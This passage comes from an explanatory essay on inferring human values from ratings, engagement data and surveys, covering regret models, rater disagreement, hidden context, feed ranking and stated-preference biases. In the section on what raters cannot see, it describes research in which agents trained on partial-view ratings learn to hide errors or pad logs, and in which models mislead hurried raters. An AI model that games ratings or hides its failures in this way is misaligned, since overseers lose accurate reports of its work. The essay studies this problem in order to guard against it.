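where the value of a position is the most reward that the system could still collect from it. Say a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The first car starts in a safe position worth 0 and ends in one worth −100, so the clip's regret is 100. The second car starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, a position worth −1. It loses 1 and ends up safe, so its regret is 0.

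How much we can learn from ratings depends on what raters compare. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching its goal. Raters who compare the total reward in clips of equal length would give the same ratings if the robot instead gained 1 point per step, because the change adds the same amount to both clips. But a robot that gained a point per step would do best never to reach the goal. Raters who compared regret, which is how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, would therefore give different ratings in the two cases.

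Suppose an AI agent can accept or decline a bet that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. Raters who compare total reward and never make mistakes will prefer a clip of a win to one of a declined bet, and a declined bet to a loss. Their preferences would be the same if the prize were 9, although the agent should then decline. If the prize is 11, raters who compare regret will prefer a clip in which the agent accepts, even if it loses, but if the prize is 9, they will prefer one in which it declines. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited ratings of every possible pair of clips always reveal which policies are best if raters compare regret, but not always if they compare total reward.

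The researchers taught 50 participants a game about a delivery van, with rewards described as amounts of money, and collected 1,812 choices between clips. The regret model did modestly better than the total-reward model. It gave the participants' choices a geometric average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for a coin toss. Both models produced nearly the best policy when trained on large shares of the data, but the regret model did so more often with small shares. However, the regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

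A rater may prefer a chatbot reply that asks what the user means to one that guesses, because the question will lead to a better answer later. If a developer assumes the rater values questions for their own sake, the resulting chatbot could keep asking them indefinitely.

### What a split vote means

Raters often disagree. If half of them choose A and half choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives both answers the same score, but the split could have several causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three extreme cases. The raters may all be equally unsure and answer at random. They may belong to two camps, each of which always chooses the same answer. Or they may have no preference and pick at random because they have to choose.

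| | Unsure raters | Two camps | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share who pick A** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Two different raters disagree** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **The same rater, asked twice, gives different answers** | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| **Share who abstain if they can** | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that if each rater answers anonymously and only once, no amount of data is enough to tell whether raters are unsure, split into two camps, or have no preference. The difference matters because a developer should average out the noise of unsure raters, offer different answers to the two camps, and ask a better question of people with no preference.

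A lopsided vote is ambiguous too. If 73% of raters pick A, the other 27% may firmly prefer B. It may also be that nobody prefers B, 46% prefer A, and the other 54% have no preference and split evenly.

Asking the same people twice reveals how much of the disagreement is persistent. Give each rater a number from −1 to 1, which is their probability of picking A minus their probability of picking B. The persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of this number across raters. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

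τ/2 = (how often two different raters disagree) − (how often one rater disagrees with themselves)

Suppose half the raters pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick B 90% of the time. Two raters chosen at random disagree 50% of the time. A single rater asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The difference is 0.32, so τ is 0.64. It would be 1 if each rater always gave the same answer, and 0 if all the raters were equally likely to pick A.

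Asking raters the same question again cannot distinguish those who are unsure from those with no preference, because both change their answers half the time. Letting raters abstain does distinguish them, but it doesn't distinguish unsure raters from raters split into two opposing camps. Developers need both methods to tell all three cases apart, but they would not have to use them on every rater. In simulations with 512 one-off ratings of each comparison, a rule based on those ratings alone chose the right response about as often as guessing would. Adding a few dozen repeated ratings and a few dozen ratings with the option to abstain made the rule reliable.

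Real raters, unlike simulated ones, may violate two of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that a rater's second answer does not depend on the first, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make disagreement look more settled than it is. It also assumes that people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose. If they tend to pick the answer on the left, even the estimate of the overall share who prefer A will be wrong.

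Two raters with the same values may still consistently disagree because one thinks "better" means more accurate and the other thinks it means easier to read. Saravanan and colleagues cite an analysis of real ratings in which vague tasks, differences in style and refusals to answer often caused the disagreement. To find out what caused a particular disagreement, a developer would have to ask the raters what they thought they were judging.

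Some methods track who gave each rating and estimate how much to trust each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives every rater a trust value, which multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater whose choices look random gets a value near zero. A rater who consistently opposes the learned scores gets a negative value, so the method reverses that person's ratings and learns from them.

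If we reverse the sign of every score and every trust value, the predicted ratings stay the same. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with planners and rewards. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by assuming that reliable raters outnumber hostile ones, and in simulations where this was true, their method found the correct signs about 99% of the time. The assumption seems reasonable for detecting sabotage, but if 30% of raters sincerely want the opposite of what the rest want, the method will treat their ratings as further evidence for the majority's view.

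### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences ratings but is missing from the reward model's training data, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college.

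Suppose students rate two AI answers, one that mentions a grant for poorer students and one that doesn't. Most of the raters, 80%, come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them. The other 20% need the grant, and the information is worth 20 to them. Mentioning the grant is therefore worth 3.2 on average. But 80% of the raters prefer the answer that leaves it out, so the reward model gives that answer the higher score. The ratings would be the same if the information were worth only 2 to the poorer students, which would make its average value −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

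They also prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, a reward model ranks answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization follows the same rule.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to each of the other answers, so A wins 55% of its comparisons. But B beats C every time and A 45% of the time, an average of 72.5%, so B gets the highest score. Many people would accept this result, since nobody ranks B last. It is harder to defend a method under which A would have won if the developers had left C out. Raters also have a reason to lie, because if the 55% pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 45% of its comparisons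 and A would come first.

Hidden context causes no problem if it amounts to random noise of the same kind for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks answers by their average value. Problems arise when an influence affects some answers more than others, as family income does with the Pell Grant.

Raters' instructions can also be hidden context. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a data set in which raters compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

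| Reward model trained on | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores for each answer | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The researchers judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by another. This roughly halved how often the model favoured harmful answers, without requiring data on which instructions each rater had received.

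### Richer ratings

Comparisons between two answers can also hide what different groups of raters want. In 2025, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis showed that such comparisons cannot identify groups with different preferences but rankings of three answers can, according to Saravanan and colleagues.

When each person compares only one pair of answers, the results can hide differences between populations. In one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair. Full rankings would show that B is always in the middle in the first population and C in the second, which would matter to a developer looking for a compromise.

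Fang and colleagues model each answer as having an average value and a spread, so that the model can represent a joke that people either love or hate. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers, because doubling all of them leaves the predicted choices the same. They therefore suggest also asking whether each answer passes two fixed standards, or *anchors*, such as "acceptable" and "excellent", which makes it possible to determine the numbers.

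Suppose half the raters call each of two answers excellent, but 84% call the first answer acceptable and only 60% the second. If the standard for acceptable is 0, the standard for excellent is 1, and the values raters place on each answer follow a bell curve, then both answers have an average value of 1, because half the raters put them above that. The first has a standard deviation of 1, because 84% of a bell curve lies above the point one standard deviation below its average. The second has a standard deviation of about 4. Asking raters to choose between the two answers would have produced a 50–50 split, which doesn't show that they disagree far more about the second.

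This requires "excellent" to mean the same thing to everyone. The spread does not show whether people fall into stable groups or are just inconsistent, so developers would still need to repeat questions. In their experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues also took the anchor labels from other reward models and from language models used as judges. Their method outperformed the alternatives, but it is still unknown whether people can apply two fixed standards consistently.

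### What raters cannot see

In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes praised the hand when it was only between the ball and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses this case to show how raters' false beliefs about what an AI system did can lead them to reward the wrong behaviour.

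Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically analyse the mistakes raters make when they can't see everything the AI does. They assume that raters estimate how good each outcome is from what they can see, and then choose by the softmax rule. A developer who assumes that raters see everything will train the system to produce outcomes that look good.

In one example, an AI agent can try to install software, and the rater sees only a log. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a failure with an error message the agent has hidden is worth −6, because it is harder to fix. If the software doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−6) or never tried (0), and so assigns the log an expected value of −3.

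| | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shows error messages | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent hides error messages | 2 | 3.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide its errors. Hiding errors would look worse to the rater than showing them only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and the rater therefore assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent will then learn in training to fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

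They call the first pattern *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not the best, it must involve at least one of the two. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees, but not that the system intends to deceive anyone. Lang and Forré also cite some direct evidence of the problem. In experiments from 2024, language models trained on ratings misled people who had little time or expertise into overestimating the models' answers.

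If developers knew what raters believed, they could partly correct for those beliefs. A successful installation may look the same in the log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. If the rater thinks both are equally likely and rates such a log as worth 10, the ratings fit a value of 10 for each, but they also fit −80 for a success with error messages on and 100 for one with them off, since these average 10. An agent trained on the second pair of values would turn its error messages off. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account produced it in three, once by luck.

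In other cases, the rater's beliefs and ratings together determine the value of everything the system might do, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs then causes only a small error in the inferred values. That is encouraging because nobody will ever know a rater's beliefs exactly.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a system does. Lang and Forré therefore suggest describing a rater's beliefs by a few features that the rater cares about, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. The program's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater likes it. The rating depends on which features the rater thinks the program has.

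In a simpler example, a child rates four stories, and the developers know how strongly each feature is present in each story and that the child perceives this correctly:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Story 4 has the same features as two copies of story 2 plus one more unit of non-linear plot. Story 2 has a rating of 1 and story 4 has a rating of 4, so a unit of non-linear plot must be worth 4 − 2 = 2 to the child. Moral lessons must then be worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. These four ratings are enough to predict how much the child will like any other story, as long as only these four features matter.

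Suppose a rater judges computer programs and never notices their security flaws. The ratings contain no information about how much the rater minds such flaws, and would be the same if the rater liked them. Adding one program with a flaw that the rater does notice solves this problem. The programs with unnoticed flaws can stay in the data, as long as the developers know the rater missed those flaws.

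A model of the rater's beliefs therefore has to include the features that matter to the rater, because leaving one out distorts how much the others seem to matter, as leaving out temperature did for cold drinks. It also has to identify those features in the system's actual behaviour, even where the rater could not. Finally, it has to represent which features the rater thought were present. If the rater missed a flaw and rated the program highly, a model that treats the flaw as noticed will wrongly imply that the rater doesn't mind flaws.

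The model can use different concepts from the rater's own. Lang and Forré prove that this works if the model's features can represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct model allows, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity under those features. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, which may already contain the concepts that people use. They report no experiments, and the hardest part of their proposal is finding out what raters believed. A rater who praises a hand in front of a ball probably thinks it is holding the ball, because hardly anyone would want it to hover there. It is much harder to guess what a rater took in while skimming a thousand lines of code.

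Developers can also reduce the problem by giving raters more information. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything, or letting raters question the system about what it did. Questioning the system helps only if its answers are true, and a rater who could not see the error messages may not be able to check those answers.

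## Can clicks and other engagement be turned into a measure of value?

Social media platforms treat what users do as evidence of what they like, even though people scrolling are mostly not trying to tell anyone anything. People who rate AI answers, by contrast, know that someone will use their choices to learn what people like. A platform predicts which posts each user will click, like, share, reply to or linger on, and puts the posts with the most predicted *engagement* near the top. Billions of people use these platforms, which makes this the largest practical attempt to use people's behavior to learn what they want.

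Each kind of engagement can mislead about what people value. People click a link before they have seen what is behind it, so a click may show only that the headline made them curious. Someone may watch one tempting video after another and wish they had gone to bed. A reply takes more effort, but people also reply because they are angry. A share shows that the user wants others to see a post, perhaps to mock it. Even a like is ambiguous. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter users also liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

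Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, provide evidence about replies. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then compared how important each value was to a user with how strongly its presence in a post predicted engagement:

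| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Reposts and likes fitted what people said they cared about, but replies hardly did. Yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats in particular reply to posts they object to, and that the feed then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation, and only about 65 of the 961 recorded engagements (6.8%) were replies.

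### Value as a hidden yes-or-no variable

A platform that decided by hand how many clicks a reply is worth would have little to base the number on, and the right number would change. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. In 2021 Milli and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of such evidence from data, borrowing from *measurement theory*, which social scientists use to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

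In their model, a user either values a tweet or doesn't. A diagram called a *Bayesian network* specifies what directly affects what. For instance, whether a user replies depends on whether they value the tweet, but they must open it first. The aim is to calculate the probability that the user values the tweet, given everything they did with it.

So far the hidden variable could stand for anything that affects all these behaviours, such as how much free time the user has. An *anchor* ties the variable to value. Here the anchor is a behaviour that the designers assume is connected to value, whereas the anchors in rating data are fixed standards. Milli and colleagues chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody clicks it on a tweet they value.

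A simplified example shows how an anchor works. Suppose people click "See less often" on 20% of the posts they don't value and, by accident, on 2% of the posts they do. If v is the share of cooking videos that people value, the share that draw the click is

0.20 × (1 − v) + 0.02 × v

The platform observes that 5.6% of cooking videos draw this response. If v is the share of cooking videos that people value, then 0.20 − 0.18v = 0.056, so v is 0.8, or 80%. The platform gets this figure without asking people about any of the videos. Repeating the calculation for posts that people replied to or lingered on would show how strongly each behaviour indicates value.

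The answer depends heavily on the assumed 20%:

| Assumed share of unvalued posts that draw the click | Inferred share of cooking videos that people value |
|---|---|
| 40% | 91% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 5% | −20% |

The platform would know that 5% was wrong, because it gives a negative share, which is impossible. But the other three figures all give believable answers, and the platform could not tell from the clicks which is right.

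If the same error applies to every kind of post, it does little harm to a ranking, because the posts with the fewest "See less often" clicks still come first. An error that affects only some kinds of post does more harm. Suppose people seldom click the button on tempting videos, even ones they regret watching, so that they click it on only 7% of the tempting videos they don't value and 2% of those they do. If they click it on 5.6% of all tempting videos, they value 28% of them. A platform that assumed they click it on 20% of the tempting videos they don't value would estimate that they value 80%.

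### What the Twitter measure assumed

Milli and colleagues applied their method to notifications about tweets, using three days of data from a system with millions of users. They assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on a notification they value, and that half of all notifications are valued. If 10% of all notifications draw the click, then 20% of the unvalued ones must. They chose the figure of one half themselves, and argue that it hardly matters because it only rescales the results. That seems fair for choosing the best notification, but less so for deciding whether any is worth sending.

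The method also requires the anchor to carry information about value whatever else the user has done, and clicking it must not cause any other behaviour. A click on "See less often" must mean the same thing whether or not the user opened the tweet first. Finally, when users don't value a notification, their chance of clicking "See less often" may depend on how they reached the tweet, but not on whether it contained a tempting video.

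Milli and colleagues also had to estimate how often users click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. To do so, they compared notifications that Twitter had once sent at random with others that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose users clicked on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. Users must then click on 10% of the notifications they don't value and 30% of those they do, since the average of 10 and 30 is 20.

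They warn that this method is rough and should be used with care. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, users might click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value. In the example, catchier wording might account for part of the rise from 10% to 20%, and the estimate of 30% would then be too high.

### Judging the measure without engagement figures

Companies usually test a new ranking by checking whether engagement rises. Milli and colleagues reported no engagement figures, because if value differs from engagement, a rise in engagement would not show that they had measured value. They instead used the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing, which describes five kinds of evidence that a measure is *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to.

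To test a measure of value built from engagement, researchers can ask whether the platform records enough kinds of behaviour to capture value and whether users act for the reasons the model assumes. They can also check whether the parts of the model relate to each other as expected, whether the measure predicts users' survey answers, and whether users complain or leave once the platform starts ranking by it.

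Milli and colleagues expected every behaviour except turning off notifications to raise the probability that a user valued a notification above the starting 50%, and a like to raise it more than a click. A simple model that treated the behaviours as independent, given value, produced mostly negative probabilities. In a second model, clicking on a notification seemed to be evidence against valuing it. The researchers realised that people often open a tweet to find out what it is before they click "See less often", and added this link to the model.

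| What the user did | Probability of value without the link | Probability of value with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked the tweet | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted it | 72% | 96% |
| Lingered for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

The final model also picked up subtler patterns that people would be unlikely to think of when setting weights by hand. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (91%) if the notification had brought the user there from the phone's home screen, but not if the user was already in the app (64%).

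Milli and colleagues revised their model after seeing results they thought were wrong, so its agreement with their expectations is weaker evidence than if the first version had matched them. Some of the final numbers are also hard to believe. Lingering counts for more than a like, and a reply counts for almost as much as a like. Someone who replies in anger and never clicks "See less often" will look satisfied. Comparing the model's results with survey answers could have tested this.

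### Impulse and second thoughts

When a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host can't tell from that alone whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this case to introduce a model of someone scrolling through a feed. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from greed.

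The user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each post, there is a probability q that the considered side still wants more. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but each post has a probability p of triggering an impulse to look at the next one. If a post is worth v to the considered side while its interest lasts, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W, then on average

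posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers posts the user wants and the second covers posts viewed on impulse. If v is 3 and W is 1, each wanted post adds 2 to the value of the visit, and each post viewed on impulse subtracts 1.

| Wanted posts | Impulsive posts | Posts per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
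| 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 0 | 14 | 28 |
| 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |

A platform whose average visit grows from 10 posts to 14 cannot tell whether it has made visits better or worse, and observing more visits would not help. Someone who wants 10 posts on average and views 4 more on impulse has the same mix of long and short visits as someone who wants 5 and views 9 more, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of every visit length unchanged.

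The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit. If the platform in the last row made its posts slightly more tempting, so that the user viewed 24 on impulse, a visit would be worth −4. The user's considered side would foresee this and choose not to visit. Engagement would therefore rise steadily as the posts became more tempting, then drop to zero.

In this model, more tempting posts may also be more enjoyable, and increasing both can then help the user up to a point but harm them beyond it. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption, though one many people would agree with.

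Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, conclude that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not just predict their behaviour. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn the time an echo takes into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels through water, and recording more echoes would not replace that knowledge.

They cite an audit of Facebook in which the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued these posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show this pattern. They favour the explanation that people choose friends deliberately but scroll through posts almost automatically, and that the News Feed learns from the automatic behaviour.

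Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviours, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two disagree, a platform should be wary of relying on clicks. It could also survey a small number of users to learn how behaviour relates to satisfaction, and apply what it learns to everyone else. Search engines have had some success with a simpler correction. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, even when a better result is further down, so engineers discount clicks on the top results. Correcting for clicks driven by anger or temptation is harder, and Kleinberg and colleagues know of no formal technique that does it.

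### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension copy the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

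| | Engagement feed compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users want such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users want such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

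Engagement ranking did slightly better than no ranking, so engagement contains some information about what people want. But it made the selection of political tweets worse by the users' own account. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so a company that judged the feed by time spent would not have noticed this problem.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But they mostly left out hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side remained about as common. The re-ranking may not show what a full feed would look like, because it used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement. The participants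 were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The audit used the latest tweets from followed accounts as a baseline because people choose whom to follow, but the feed influences those choices too. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on wellbeing. It also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched the algorithm off.

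### Changing the feed

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later tested five other rankings, meant to reduce hostility between political parties or provide better news. The researchers used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. On average, people spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and they reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations). Because the researchers combined the reports from all three platforms, we can't tell whether people spent more time on X while liking it less, or had worse experiences only on Facebook and Reddit.

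A smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), points to a wider gap. Young adults put together their own news feeds, which resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

Companies have started to use survey answers to help rank content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how users would answer a survey. Facebook now uses this model alongside likes and watch time to recommend short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook asks users, "How well does this video match your interests?" The survey probably catches many accidental clicks. But someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a casino video matches his interests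 very well.

Some of these projects try to move beyond engagement but still use it to measure their success. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) used 5.1% of a video platform's traffic to test a ranking that learns from questionnaires. Users' questionnaire answers improved, but the paper also counts watch time as a measure of satisfaction. Because people may click on a video and not enjoy it, *MTRec* (2025) tries to infer the hidden "mental reward" behind their clicks. Its evidence of success on a live platform is a rise of about 7% in average viewing time. By that standard, the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would report a 40% improvement when visits grew from 10 posts to 14, even if the user wished they had skipped all four extra posts.

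## Does asking people what they value solve the problem?

Facebook surveys its viewers because clicks can mislead, and Ben's observer could likewise ask him what he thinks is in the can. If he says "tuna", the observer can distinguish his belief from his desire, which purchases alone would not allow, however many there were. Mr Smith could say what he thinks his wife's chances are. Asking also reveals values that choices don't show, such as the hope that a missing friend is living a good life somewhere.

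But an answer is only one more piece of evidence. It depends on what the person values, how they understand the question, how well they know themselves and how they want to be seen. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also covers speech, because a person's policy includes everything they would say. A planner that ignores its rewards could make Lena say "I want to stop smoking" regardless of what she wants. To learn anything from her answer, her friends must assume that people usually say roughly what they want. This assumption is modest, but researchers have found several ways it fails.

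### Saying and paying

Economists often ask people how much they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as the protection of a wetland. People tend to name more than they would really pay, which is called *hypothetical bias*. If a woman says $40, she may be willing to pay $40, or she may be willing to pay $20 and have doubled the figure. Her answer alone can't distinguish these cases, because it gives only the product of her true value and the factor by which she exaggerates.

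To measure the exaggeration, researchers compare what people say they would pay with what they or similar people actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, collected 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but a few very large ratios, the largest of them 25, raised the mean to 2.60. The exaggeration also grew with the amount. In the paper's simplest statistical model, people who said they would pay $10 would actually pay about $10, and people who said $32.50 would pay about half that.

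Other reviews give different averages. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found that stated payments averaged 3.2 times actual ones across 159 comparisons, or 1.79 times when they pooled the studies statistically. They warn that many studies used different methods to measure the two. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put the average exaggeration at 21%.

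If everyone exaggerated everything by the same factor, an observer could correct for it by dividing by that factor, and the ranking of people's values would be right even without the correction. The wide spread of ratios makes a common factor unlikely. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that survey designers can reduce the exaggeration by asking people how certain they are or by stressing that their answers will have consequences.

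Some recent experiments have found no significant difference between hypothetical and real choices. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, explains that hypothetical choices can still give a biased estimate of a treatment's effect, such as how much a label adds to what people will pay. Suppose shoppers say they would pay $4 for plain coffee, and do pay $4. They also say they would pay $6 for coffee with a sustainability label, but really pay $4.50. An experiment with only plain coffee would find no bias, but the label adds $2 to what shoppers say they would pay and only $0.50 to what they do pay. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the usual test could even get the direction of the bias in the treatment effect wrong.

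All these comparisons treat what people actually pay as the true measure of how much they value something. Murphy and colleagues state this as an assumption, but it is doubtful for something like a wetland. A woman who values the wetland at $40 may pay $20 because she hopes other people will cover the rest.

### Defending choices they did not make

When asked for their reasons, people sometimes explain choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 13% of the 354 swapped trials, and in at most 26% counting those who claimed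 afterwards to have noticed. In the other trials, they justified the swapped photograph as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*.

People can fail to notice when their answers have been changed, even when the answers are moral opinions rather than low-stakes choices between unfamiliar faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% accepted at least one reversal. People with stronger opinions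 noticed more often, but even for the most extreme ratings, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on 50 people who were comparing AI answers. Four times for each person, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected. They did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One person picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer as accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

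Wu concludes that the ratings used to train language models may not reflect stable preferences. The experiment does not quite show this, because Wu changed the answers only after people had chosen. A rater may sincerely prefer A, forget which one it was, and defend B out of politeness. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap afterwards, and some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the swapped one. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, likewise found that Argentine participants were less confident about swapped answers even when they had not noticed the swap. The original preference seems to survive in part. It is safer to conclude that people's explanations of their choices are weak evidence about what caused them, so asking Lena why she smokes at parties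 is not a reliable way to find out what she wants.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also contradict themselves without any trickery. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets such as these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% (win $4) | 1% (lose $1) | $3.95 |
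| Long shot | 33% (win $16) | 67% (lose $2) | $3.94 |

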